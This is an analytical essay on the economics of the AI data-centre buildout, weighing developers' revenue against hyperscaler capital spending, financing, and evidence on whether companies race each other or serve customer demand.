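Cahn doubles Nvidia's expected yearly revenue because the chips make up about half the cost of a data centre. He doubles the result again so that the companies selling AI services on these machines can earn a 50 percent margin. His $600 billion figure corresponds to Nvidia sales of $150 billion a year.

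Cahn's $600 billion was an estimate of the revenue that equipment bought in one year would have to generate over its lifetime, as a passage quoted in Buteau's *Lessons from David Cahn* makes clear. The press often took the figure as a yearly requirement, as in Tom's Hardware's *AI industry needs to earn $600 billion per year*. If the equipment lasts six years, $600 billion over its lifetime is $100 billion a year. The yearly requirement would reach $600 billion only after the companies had kept buying at the same rate for six years and had all of that equipment in use at once.

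Cahn has since raised the figure twice, most recently in July 2026. The table compares his estimates with the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, taken from *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Annualised revenue, or run rate, projects recent sales over a full year.

| Date of estimate | Lifetime revenue needed for one year's purchases, $ billion | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, $ billion |
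|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 200 | 2.1 (start of 2024) |
| June 2024 | 600 | between 2.1 and 6.5 |
| June 2025 | 840 | between 6.5 (start of 2025) and 30 (start of 2026) |
| July 2026 | 1,500 | 105 (August 2026) |

The two developers' revenue grew fiftyfold from the start of 2024 to August 2026, while Cahn's requirement grew 7.5-fold from his first estimate. Revenue has risen from about 1 percent of the requirement to 7 percent, but the gap in dollars is much wider. Applying the same method to Nvidia's data-centre sales of $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026 would give a requirement of about $1.7 trillion. *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) also gives a cumulative requirement of $3 trillion for the investment since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

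The method is deliberately simple. It includes no explicit return for investors, treats a dollar of revenue in 2031 as equal to one in 2026, and leaves out chips from other makers, such as Google's TPUs.

Banks have published even larger totals, but these are often estimates of spending alone. Lee and Greenbaum put AI capex at $765 billion in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031, for a total of $7.6 trillion over the six years. They started from Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's sales and did not examine whether customers would pay for what the spending produces. If the split between servers and buildings is the same as before, servers last six years, and the return is 10 percent, that spending would require about $1.5 trillion of revenue in 2032, before operating costs.

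### What the developers earn

Anthropic's figures come from the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI publishes no comparable accounts, so several of its figures come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion (unnamed source) | $17.0 billion |
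| Growth on previous quarter | nearly 50% (unnamed source) | 47% |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion (unnamed source) | $0.6 billion |
| Annualised revenue at end of September | close to $50 billion (finance chief) | $68 billion (quarter's revenue times four) |
| Spending commitments | about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade | $895 billion, nearly all for computing |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports OpenAI's revenue, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports its loss. OpenAI's annualised revenue is more than four times its quarterly revenue because sales were growing during the quarter. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives Anthropic's exact figures.

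Both companies' growth has recently slowed, at different times. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third, while an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blamed computing bought at short notice, which costs it significantly more than computing under long contracts. It also cited $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million, which suggests that competition is already reducing the revenue from a given amount of computing.

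OpenAI's slowdown came later. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before and nearly 20 percent below its internal forecast, according to unnamed people in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which carries a *Wall Street Journal* report. The sources blamed a weak reception for its latest model, GPT-6.2. In October, OpenAI still expected $70 billion by the end of the year, according to another unnamed source in Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2026).

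In August, You and Bye asked whether that year's acceleration was a one-time effect of AI coding agents becoming good enough to sell widely. The autumn figures fit that explanation, but two flat months at one company are weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, particularly when its quarterly sales had almost tripled in a year.

The developers signed their contracts on the assumption that fast growth will return. If OpenAI's $750 billion of commitments fell due evenly from 2027 to 2030, the company would owe about $190 billion a year, nearly four times its current annualised revenue. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that Anthropic, too, will need yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has promised to spend.

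### Counting each dollar once

Adding the developers' revenue to the cloud companies' revenue would overstate what AI earns. Suppose customers pay Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Amazon $60 of it for servers. The two companies report $160 of revenue, but only $100 came from outside them. Their contracted future revenue overlaps in the same way, because Amazon's backlog includes Anthropic's commitments.

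The cloud companies' revenue alone would also overstate what AI earns, because some of their customers are paying with investors' money. OpenAI had $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, so its customers covered less than half of its costs.

The two developers' revenue figures aren't fully comparable either. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that when a customer buys Anthropic's models through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense. OpenAI counts only its own share of such sales. This difference makes Anthropic's revenue look larger relative to OpenAI's than it is.

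You and Bye cite an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that removes the double counting. It put the revenue of the whole generative AI industry at about $175 billion a year as of June 2026. Generative AI means models that produce text, images, code and other content.

That figure allows a rough test. If we again assume that the five largest spenders would have kept their capex at $150 billion a year without the AI boom, they will have put about $910 billion into AI from 2024 to 2026. With operating costs included, the payback condition requires this equipment to earn its owners about $223 billion in 2027 if servers last six years, or $317 billion if they last three.

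The owners of data centres receive only part of what customers pay for AI, since developers also have staff and other expenses. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, almost 60 percent of its revenue. If that share is typical, the owners receive $105 billion of the industry's $175 billion in revenue. Industry revenue would have to reach roughly $370 billion to $530 billion in 2027 to cover the requirement, two to three times its level in June 2026.

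Whether that is likely depends on which recent period one extrapolates from. At the developers' third-quarter growth rate, revenue would triple in less than a year. At OpenAI's rate in October and November, it would stay flat. If the five companies spend $1.09 trillion in 2027, as Wachter and Wachter estimate, the same calculation gives a revenue requirement of $445 billion to $615 billion for 2028, about twice the figure for 2027, so revenue would then have to double in a year.

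The test's $175 billion leaves out the advertising income that AI helps Meta and Google earn, but its costs also leave out the neoclouds' data centres. Current revenue does not cover the spending, and the companies' case depends on growth that has not happened yet.

### Paying before the revenue arrives

A company can spend ahead of its revenue as long as it has cash or can raise it. The four largest hyperscalers had $62.4 billion of free cash flow in the twelve months to September 2026, down 70 percent from $209.1 billion a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

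The hyperscalers' operating cash flow has not fallen. Amazon's rose 30 percent in the year to March 2026, but its free cash flow still fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion (The Next Web, 2026). In July, analysts raised their five-year forecasts of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow, but they raised their capex forecasts by even more and so expected less total free cash flow, according to *Consensus Just Revised Up Capex for Hyperscalers* (Slok, 2026).

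In June, Epoch AI (2026) projected that the capex of the four companies and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. It fitted an exponential curve to each series from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, and found that capex was growing by about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow by about 23 percent. The projected crossing ranged from the second to the fourth quarter of 2026, depending on where the cash-flow curve started.

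| Company | Projected crossing | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already crossed | – |
| Amazon | Mid-2026 | Negative |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | Minus $9.1 billion |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | Negative |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | Positive |

The projection for the group seems to have been about right. Fitzgerald's twelve-month total of free cash flow for the four companies fell by $88 billion between June and September, so they generated $88 billion less in the third quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025. They averaged $52 billion a quarter in the year to September 2025, so their combined free cash flow in the latest quarter was probably around minus $36 billion. Alphabet and Meta went negative earlier than their own trends implied. A European fine and the cost of inventory for TPU sales contributed to Alphabet's negative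 cash flow.

The companies have turned to outside money. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $121 billion of US corporate bonds in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, according to Bank of America figures cited in *The Crossover*, a newsletter (scenarica, 2026). It also cites a Morgan Stanley projection that borrowers would issue $570 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, of which they had issued $236 billion by May. Alphabet raised another $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

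Lenders distinguish sharply between the companies. In July the credit rating agency Moody's warned that the spending could threaten credit quality at Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave, which together had about $460 billion of direct debt. But The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026) reports that the ratings of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta were in little doubt. Oracle's were much weaker. Moody's rated it two notches above junk, the grade for risky debt, and S&P Global had cut it to one notch above. Oracle's capital spending was 174 percent of its operating cash flow in its 2026 financial year, up from 47 percent four years before, according to Calcalist.

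Shareholders have reacted unevenly. Alphabet lost $500 billion of market value in a single day after its October results, the worst trading day in its history. This was partly because search had slowed, and Chittum reports that investors feared AI was taking business from it. Amazon's shares also fell, while Microsoft's rose after it beat forecasts and reported less capex than analysts had predicted. Alphabet's July results are better evidence of worry about capex. Its shares fell by more than 7 percent after it reported a record quarterly profit and raised its spending forecast by $15 billion.

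None of this has stopped the spending. A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, but Alphabet and Amazon can still borrow. Oracle has less room to borrow and would probably have to cut back first if lenders lost confidence.

### Could finance stop a developer?

The developers depend on outside money more than the largest hyperscalers do. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. The study traces nearly $50 billion that lenders have since provided for it.

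Most of the money, $34.5 billion, is for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. A company created for the purpose borrows from investors, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover part of their money from the machines. Broadcom, which benefits when customers install more TPU systems, has promised to cover much of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

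The interest rates show how lenders price the risk. The largest part of the debt, $24 billion with Broadcom's support, pays 5.75 percent, while another $4.5 billion without it pays 8.5 percent. Epoch AI treats the 2.75-percentage-point difference as the most that Broadcom's support could be worth, because the lenders it protects are also repaid first, which lowers their rate too. On $24 billion, that is at most $660 million of interest a year.

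Another $15.2 billion of debt pays for data centres at five sites. The cloud company Fluidstack rents them for Anthropic's use, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site the debt carries 7.75 percent interest, which, according to the study, suggests that lenders see considerable risk even with Google's support.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing for leading developers. The evidence supports this for Anthropic in early 2026. Repaying $34.5 billion over five years at 6 percent costs about $8.2 billion a year. That would have been nearly all of Anthropic's annualised revenue when it announced the plan, but the growth its lenders were counting on has so far reduced the share to about an eighth.

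The arrangement is less certain to survive a downturn. Google and Broadcom have backed Anthropic with their own credit, so they would have to pay out just as demand for their chips was falling. Investors have also become more selective. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its public offering in November, while OpenAI reduced the size of its latest funding round and the valuation it sought, as Hindustan Times reports. OpenAI was still valued at $1.25 trillion.

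### What a shortfall would prove

The $730 billion of equipment could still be a good investment even if it brings in $100 billion in its first year, after operating costs, instead of the $165 billion it needs. If that income grows by 20 percent a year, six years of it are worth about $686 billion today. The buildings would still have 14 years of use left, worth about another $100 billion. The total of $786 billion is more than the equipment cost, but reaching it depends on income growing for years after the early shortfall.

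Such growth is hard to achieve with servers that are already full, since rents usually fall as chips age. Better software could help by letting the same servers handle more work, as Meta expects with Muse.

The same first-year shortfall would also fit a race if the company bought the servers to protect existing customers, or a bubble if it wrongly expected $165 billion. Outsiders rarely see the forecasts needed to distinguish these cases. OpenAI's missed target is an exception, but it shows only that one developer overestimated its revenue over a few months.

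If revenue eventually far exceeds the cost, the bubble explanation will become much less plausible, but the race explanation will not, because companies in a race can all expect a profit, as in the Tullock contest.

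## Whether companies spend because their rivals do

How one company's plans respond to a change in another's is a more direct test than revenue. If Microsoft had to cut its budget for reasons of its own, Amazon would feel safe to cut too if it were racing, but would keep building or even build more if it had a long queue of customers.

### The reaction equation

Economists describe this kind of response with a reaction equation. In a simple version, a company's spending S in a given year is

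S = a + b·N + β·R + u.

R is the rival's spending. N is news that reaches both companies, such as a surge in orders for computing, and u covers the company's own circumstances, such as a building that is running late. The terms a and b are constants, and β measures how the company reacts to its rival's spending. If β is 0.5, the company spends an extra 50 cents for every extra dollar its rival spends. If β is zero, it ignores the rival. If β is negative, it spends less when its rival spends more, perhaps because the rival's data centres will push down the price of computing.

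Racing requires a positive β, but nobody can read β off the spending figures. Suppose two identical companies face orders (N) that grow from $15 billion to $70 billion over four years, and nothing else changes. The equation could take any of these forms:

- The companies follow each other: S = 10 + N + 0.5R.
- They ignore each other: S = 20 + 2N.
- They retreat from each other: S = 30 + 3N − 0.5R.

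In all three cases, each company spends $50 billion in the first year and $160 billion in the fourth. The cases differ only in what a company would do if something held its rival to $50 billion a year, as the last three columns of the table show.

| Year | Orders, $ billion | Each company's spending in all three cases, $ billion | Rival held to 50, company follows | Rival held to 50, company ignores | Rival held to 50, company retreats |
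|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 20 | 60 | 55 | 60 | 65 |
| 3 | 40 | 100 | 75 | 100 | 125 |
| 4 | 70 | 160 | 105 | 160 | 215 |

By the fourth year, a binding limit on the rival would cut the company's spending by $55 billion, leave it unchanged or raise it by $55 billion, depending on the case. In all three cases, an analyst who saw only the actual spending would find that the two budgets rise together, dollar for dollar. Data on orders wouldn't help distinguish the cases, because in this example orders always move with the rival's spending.

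Manski (1993) called this the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, and later explained the name in a lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006). Someone who watches a person and a mirror image move together cannot tell from the movements alone whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the observer needs to know something about how mirrors work.

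The timing of budget changes is limited evidence of whether companies are reacting to their rivals. If Amazon always raised its budget a quarter after Microsoft, it might be copying Microsoft, or it might learn of customer demand a quarter later. A company that reacts to what it expects a rival to spend can also change its own budget at the same time as the rival, or before it.

### Who raised their plans, and why

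The companies changed their 2026 forecasts several times during the year. The January, July and October figures come from Fitzgerald, whose January figure for Microsoft is his own estimate.

| 2026 capex guidance, $ billion | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | up to 190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 125–145 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
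| Microsoft | 140+ (estimate) | 190 | 175 | 170 |

Meta announced its first forecast in late January, and Alphabet and Amazon followed a week later with larger ones, according to a repost of the news article *Amazon and Google are winning the AI capex race*. This sequence is weak evidence of escalation, because companies give their forecasts when they report quarterly results, so the order mostly reflects the reporting calendar. A company that plans to spend $200 billion in a year is also unlikely to have chosen that figure in the week after Meta's announcement.

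April is a better test because all four companies reported on the same day, which the analyst Gil Luria believed had never happened before (City AM, *Big Tech results*). Alphabet and Meta both raised their spending forecasts. Microsoft announced $190 billion, when analysts had expected $154.6 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The companies could not have been responding to each other's announcements that day, because none of them could read the others' forecasts first. They may still have been responding to the same news, to their rivals' earlier spending or to what they expected their rivals to do next.

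Component prices were part of the common news. 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, attributed about $25 billion of the $190 billion to higher component prices. She also cited stronger signs of demand and expected Microsoft to remain short of capacity at least through 2026. The $190 billion was 61 percent more than the year before. Without the $25 billion, the increase would have been about 40 percent.

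Higher prices could also explain why the increases were so similar. Between January and October, Amazon raised its forecast by 10 percent, and the midpoints of Alphabet's and Meta's ranges rose by 11 and 12 percent. Companies copying each other would produce this pattern, but so would a rise in the price of memory chips that they all buy in the same market.

The price of memory also complicates the reaction equation. When Amazon orders more memory, the price rises, and Microsoft pays more for the servers it had already planned to buy. Microsoft's spending then rises because Amazon's did, although Microsoft gets no extra computing and has not tried to keep up with anyone. A study that measured spending in dollars would find a positive β even without a race. Counting servers, or the electrical power of new data centres, would be better.

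Microsoft's later forecasts show how much a company's own circumstances can matter. Its forecast fell from $190 billion to $175 billion in July because of the accounting change mentioned earlier. According to CFO Dive, Microsoft began to spread the cost of its data centres and offices over a longer period. As a result, more of its future data-centre leases will count as operating leases, which do not appear in capex, instead of finance leases, which do. It would therefore be a mistake to read the lower figure as a response to rivals or to falling demand.

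Microsoft's further cut of $5 billion in October was real, but it was involuntary because suppliers had delivered late. Azure, the company's cloud business, grew faster than expected despite the delays, and Microsoft's backlog reached $677 billion, 73 percent more than a year earlier, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. In the same round of results, Amazon and Alphabet kept their forecasts, and Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion.

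Companies explained these changes by citing prices, customers, suppliers and accounting rules, but not rivals. This is weak evidence against a race, because a finance chief who wants shareholders to accept a larger budget will naturally talk about demand, whatever else the company discussed when setting it.

### Apple and Meta

Companies that break the pattern help separate influences that usually move together, and Apple is the most obvious example. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compared capital spending with revenue at Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla (the "Magnificent Seven"). Spending at Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta rose sharply from 2023, but Apple had no comparable increase.

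The paper describes the rise as the opening of an infrastructure race. But its evidence is that several companies' spending rose at the same time, which cannot show whether they reacted to each other. Its comparisons are descriptive, and it makes no claims about cause.

Apple did not join the buildout, though it had the money, had seen the same news about AI, and competes with Google in phones and software. This is evidence against the idea that rivalry forces every large technology company to build, but much weaker evidence against a race among those that did. Apple earns its money mainly from devices, so it has no cloud customers to lose to Amazon. Companies can also use AI by paying for someone else's models and data centres, as Yu and colleagues note.

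Investors did not consistently punish Apple for staying out of the buildout. Yu and colleagues report that its shares fell notably in June 2025, when its new AI features disappointed, but held up better than those of several AI companies when fears of a bubble spread around the end of the year. If Apple's managers wanted to please shareholders, they had no consistent reason to copy their rivals.

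Meta, by contrast, has no established cloud business, so a queue of cloud customers cannot explain its capital spending forecast for 2026, which is about 60 percent of its annualised first-quarter revenue. Its data centres mainly run its own applications, which is why Carpinelli and colleagues call it a "quasi-hyperscaler".

Rivalry is one explanation for Meta's spending, and Zuckerberg's fear of being out of position fits it. But Meta also uses AI in its own products, to choose what Facebook and Instagram users see and which advertisements they get, and its revenue grew by 33 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, City AM reports. Meta was also building heavily before the boom and spent as much as Alphabet in 2022, so it did not follow the cloud companies into an unfamiliar kind of investment. Still, its applications would have to become much more valuable to justify spending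 more than four times as much as it did in 2022.

Shareholder pressure doesn't explain Meta's spending. When Meta raised its capital spending forecast by about $10 billion in April, its shares fell by around 10 percent. Alphabet raised its own forecast the same evening, and its shares jumped. Investors were more willing to pay for data centres with cloud customers than for Meta's. Zuckerberg can ignore them because he controls the votes. He either expects a return that they doubt or fears a rival more than they do.

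Comparing Apple and Meta suggests that rivals' spending does not affect all companies equally. Any such effect, β, depends on what a company has to lose. It is probably close to zero for Apple and may be large for Meta, although Meta's own plans for AI could explain the same budget.

### When Microsoft gave up leases

In early 2025 Microsoft appeared to hold back on data centres. Analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported in February that it had cancelled some leases, and in March that it had abandoned projects with about two gigawatts of capacity in the United States and Europe. They thought Microsoft had more capacity than its demand forecast required, partly because it had decided not to support some of OpenAI's additional training work. They also said that Google took over some of the abandoned capacity abroad and Meta some in the United States.

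When Microsoft withdrew, Google and Meta used the opportunity to get scarce sites and power. If they had been building only because Microsoft was, its withdrawal should have reassured them, and if they had been following its lead, they should have taken it as a warning about demand. Their response fits a negative β, meaning that companies build less when a rival builds and more when it stops. They may have wanted the capacity for their own customers, or wanted to get ahead while Microsoft hesitated, which is also a form of rivalry. The episode does not distinguish between these motives.

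It was also unlike a binding limit, because Microsoft gave up particular projects without reducing its total spending. Its capex rose by almost half in the financial year to June 2025. Google and Meta had no reason to believe it would stay out of the market, and it did not. By October 2025 Microsoft planned to increase its AI capacity by 80 percent in a year and nearly double the size of its data-centre network in two, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). Hood said, "We know we're behind. We do need to spend."

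"Behind" could mean behind customers' orders or behind other companies, though Microsoft's shortage of capacity makes the first more likely. Wachter and Wachter report that Microsoft's commitments for leases that had not yet begun grew by two thirds between June and December 2025, to $155.1 billion. The analysts' account suggests that Microsoft had been too cautious about demand, but it doesn't show that Google's and Meta's purchases changed its plans.

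### An email about Google

Internal documents can reveal motives that companies leave out of their public explanations. In June 2019, when Microsoft was considering an investment in OpenAI, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, sent an email about it to chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates. The email became public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google.

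Scott wrote that he had become "very, very worried" when he examined the gap between Google's ability to train models and Microsoft's. Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own version of BERT, a Google language model, because its infrastructure was inadequate. He judged that Microsoft was several years behind its competitors in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella forwarded the email to Hood to explain why he wanted to make the investment. The following month, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to run its work on Microsoft's cloud.

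This is unusually direct evidence that a named rival influenced a decision about computing. However, the amount was less than 1 percent of Microsoft's 2026 capex, and the decision came three years before ChatGPT. Scott feared Google's lead, but he had also learned from Google's progress what larger models and better infrastructure could do. Microsoft would have had a reason to act on that lesson even if Google had then been obliged to stop.

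### What economists have measured

No published study appears to estimate how one AI builder's capital spending responds to another's. *The AI investment race* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, comes closest to measuring the race as a whole. It models companies competing for a few dominant positions, with parameters based on company accounts and disclosed deals. In the baseline case, the modelled companies invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society, so about a third of their investment is excessive. The ratio rises to about three when demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices attract fewer extra sales.

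Like Gan's model, this one assumes a contest, so it cannot be evidence that one exists. It also compares spending with the level that would be best for society, not with what each company would spend if its rivals spent less.

*Does Firm Investment Respond to Peers' Investment?* (Bustamante and Frésard, 2017) estimates how companies in general react to their rivals' investment, using data on about 6,600 listed American companies from 1996 to 2011. It uses indirect evidence to get around the reflection problem. For example, if a furniture maker in Austin has a competitor in Boston, the Boston company's investment tends to move with that of unrelated businesses nearby, such as shoemakers, perhaps because people in the same city share information. When the Boston shoemakers invest more, the Boston furniture maker probably will too, for reasons the Austin company cannot see directly. If the Austin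 company then invests more, it is more likely to be reacting to its competitor than to news that both already had.

When competitors' investment was higher by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), a company's investment as a share of its existing fixed assets was 4.6 percentage points higher. With the indirect method, the effect fell to 3.7 points, about a tenth of the average company's investment. The plain comparison therefore overstated the reaction, as expected from the reflection problem, but most of the effect remained. When Bustamante and Frésard repeated the calculation 1,000 times with randomly chosen unrelated companies in place of the real competitors, the effect disappeared.

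In Bustamante and Frésard's model, a competitor's investment has two opposite effects. It will lower prices, which is a reason to invest less, and it reveals what the competitor knows about demand, which is a reason to invest more. Since companies invested more on balance, Bustamante and Frésard infer that learning was the stronger effect. They do not conclude that companies race. Younger companies reacted more strongly than their older competitors, and only companies that were smaller than their competitors reacted noticeably, which supports the learning explanation.

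Learning, like herding, makes β positive even when companies don't fear losing customers. It should have less effect among the hyperscalers, which are large, buy from the same suppliers and deal with many of the same AI developers, so each already knows much of what the others know. Rivalry would therefore be a more plausible explanation for a strongly positive β among hyperscalers than among small furniture makers. But the result for ordinary companies gives no reason to assume that β is strongly positive among hyperscalers.

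### A test that could settle it

A study of the hyperscalers would need an event that changes one company's spending but is otherwise unconnected to its rivals' plans. Bustamante and Frésard wanted to measure learning, so they looked for events that carried information. A test for racing needs an event that gives rivals no information about demand, such as a planning dispute that halts one company's construction. A loss of customers would be unsuitable because rivals might take it as a warning about their own demand.

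The rivals also have to understand that the event carries no information. Dessaint, Foucault and colleagues (2015) found in *Real Misvaluation Externalities* that companies cut investment significantly after withdrawals forced mutual funds to sell shares in similar companies. These sales had nothing to do with demand, but managers seem to have taken the resulting fall in share prices as bad news.

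Suppose a court stops Google from building $40 billion of data centres, and the ruling will clearly stand for several years. If Amazon then plans to spend $10 billion less than it had announced just before the ruling, its β is 10/40, or 0.25. If it plans to spend $10 billion more to serve Google's customers, its β is minus 0.25. A short delay would be a weaker test, because Amazon would expect Google to catch up.

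Microsoft's late deliveries in October came close to such an event, but they were too small to show anything. Even if Alphabet's β were 0.5, it would respond to a $5 billion cut by cutting only $2.5 billion, a quarter of the width of its guidance range. Some of the late suppliers may also serve Microsoft's rivals. Only four companies publish quarterly spending figures, which gives an analyst about 60 observations since the start of 2023, compared with the 44,013 yearly observations in Bustamante and Frésard's study. One large, well-documented event would probably be more useful than any statistical analysis of the ordinary figures.

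Amazon's response to such an event would still combine two effects, since Amazon might feel safer and also gain customers. Meta's response would be easier to interpret. If the court stopped Google, few of Google's cloud customers could switch to Meta, and the chips Google no longer bought would become cheaper for Meta. Meta would therefore be unlikely to order fewer servers unless it had been building partly to keep up with Google.

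## Whether the compute serves customers or trains new models

How companies use their servers is another clue to why they bought them. A developer that uses its servers for paying customers needs them regardless of what its rivals spend, while one that uses them to train its next model may be hurrying because its rivals are training theirs. Compute used for research and training is therefore more direct evidence on whether developers are racing for capability.

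The split of compute between serving customers and training new models can mislead in both directions as evidence of a race. A developer without rivals would still do some research, since better models attract more customers. A developer competing for users might serve them at a loss, which would look like healthy demand from outside.

### How the developers divide their compute

The most detailed early estimates are for OpenAI in 2024. Working from press reports, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference that year and about $5 billion on compute for research and development. Only about $500 million of the research and development compute went to final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, basic research and synthetic data (model-generated training material). Epoch AI points out that a competitor who learned what had worked could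 copy the results for a fraction of the original cost. If so, being first is worth less, which weakens the case for preemption.

By 2025 OpenAI was splitting its compute about evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The best 2026 figures are for Anthropic, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) derives them from the company's prospectus, using some estimates.

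| | Compute spending, $ billion | Serving users, paying or free | Research, training and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 6.8 | 26% | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 16.3 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | 2.3 | at most 49% | at least 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 8.9 | at most 34% | at least 66% |

Anthropic's research share rose while its revenue grew fourteenfold, because the cost of serving paying customers only slightly more than doubled. That cost was about 15 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026, so Anthropic was not attracting customers by selling computing below cost. Gan assumed the same research share, half, for his racing laboratories, but a developer could reach it without a race.

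Anthropic's choices are better evidence of its priorities than the percentages are. The company says customers consistently want more computing than it has. It could have served more of them by moving chips from research, and each dollar of compute it used for paying customers came with about $6.80 of revenue, though the next dollar would probably have brought in less and resellers take a cut. Yet it kept at least two thirds of its compute for research and internal use. When demand exceeded its capacity, it bought $5 billion of short-term computing at higher prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). It must therefore value the research very highly.

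Anthropic trains new models partly because they bring in most of its money. More than 80 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A monopolist's customers would also move to its newest model, so this figure does not measure rivalry. The prospectus is more direct evidence, as the blogger thezvi reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. On his reading, Anthropic plans to have its models do much of the work of improving their successors, and claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Companies have to warn investors about competition, so the claim is partly routine, but it is still a reason for research spending that would disappear if the rivals stopped.

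Some of this research is on safety rather than on making models more capable. Anthropic said 6 percent of its AI research and development compute went to safety in a sample week in July, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

### Google, Meta and everyone else

Google's figures are much vaguer and don't separate inference from training. Alphabet's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served Google Cloud in 2025, and that slightly more than half would in 2026. The cloud share includes chips that Anthropic rents and may use for training, while the rest includes Search, advertising and Google DeepMind's research.

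Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that DeepMind accounted for 46 percent of Google's working AI compute at the end of 2025, including inference for its Gemini models. The plausible range is 32 to 67 percent, and Epoch AI says the estimate involves significant guesswork. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training alone takes roughly 40 percent. If both central figures were right, only about 6 percent would remain for running Gemini, which seems too little for products that Google offers to so many people, so at least one of the estimates is probably wrong.

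Early in 2025, Meta said most of that year's capex would go to its core business, including the systems that choose posts and ads, rather than generative AI. Epoch AI estimates that about half of Meta's AI compute went to its frontier lab at the end of 2025, with a range of a third to four fifths. Much of Meta's spending may therefore have little to do with a race for better models, though it could still be a response to rivals in advertising.

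The five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. If research and training took between half and two thirds of their share, at most a quarter to a third of the world's AI compute went to developing the next generation of leading models. That proportion has probably grown since, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the world total.

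### Why the division is hard to observe

Most AI chips can both serve customers and train new models. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it allocates it. A developer could use a server to answer customers during the working day and to run experiments at night. If Amazon bought the server, its capital spending would be the same either way, so nobody can tell from its accounts how the machines are used.

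Training and inference also overlap. When Anthropic's employees use its model Claude to write code, the servers run inference, but the result may be a better model. Financial Express reports that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September. Reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score, also involves a great deal of inference. Growth in inference is therefore weaker evidence of customer demand than it appears.

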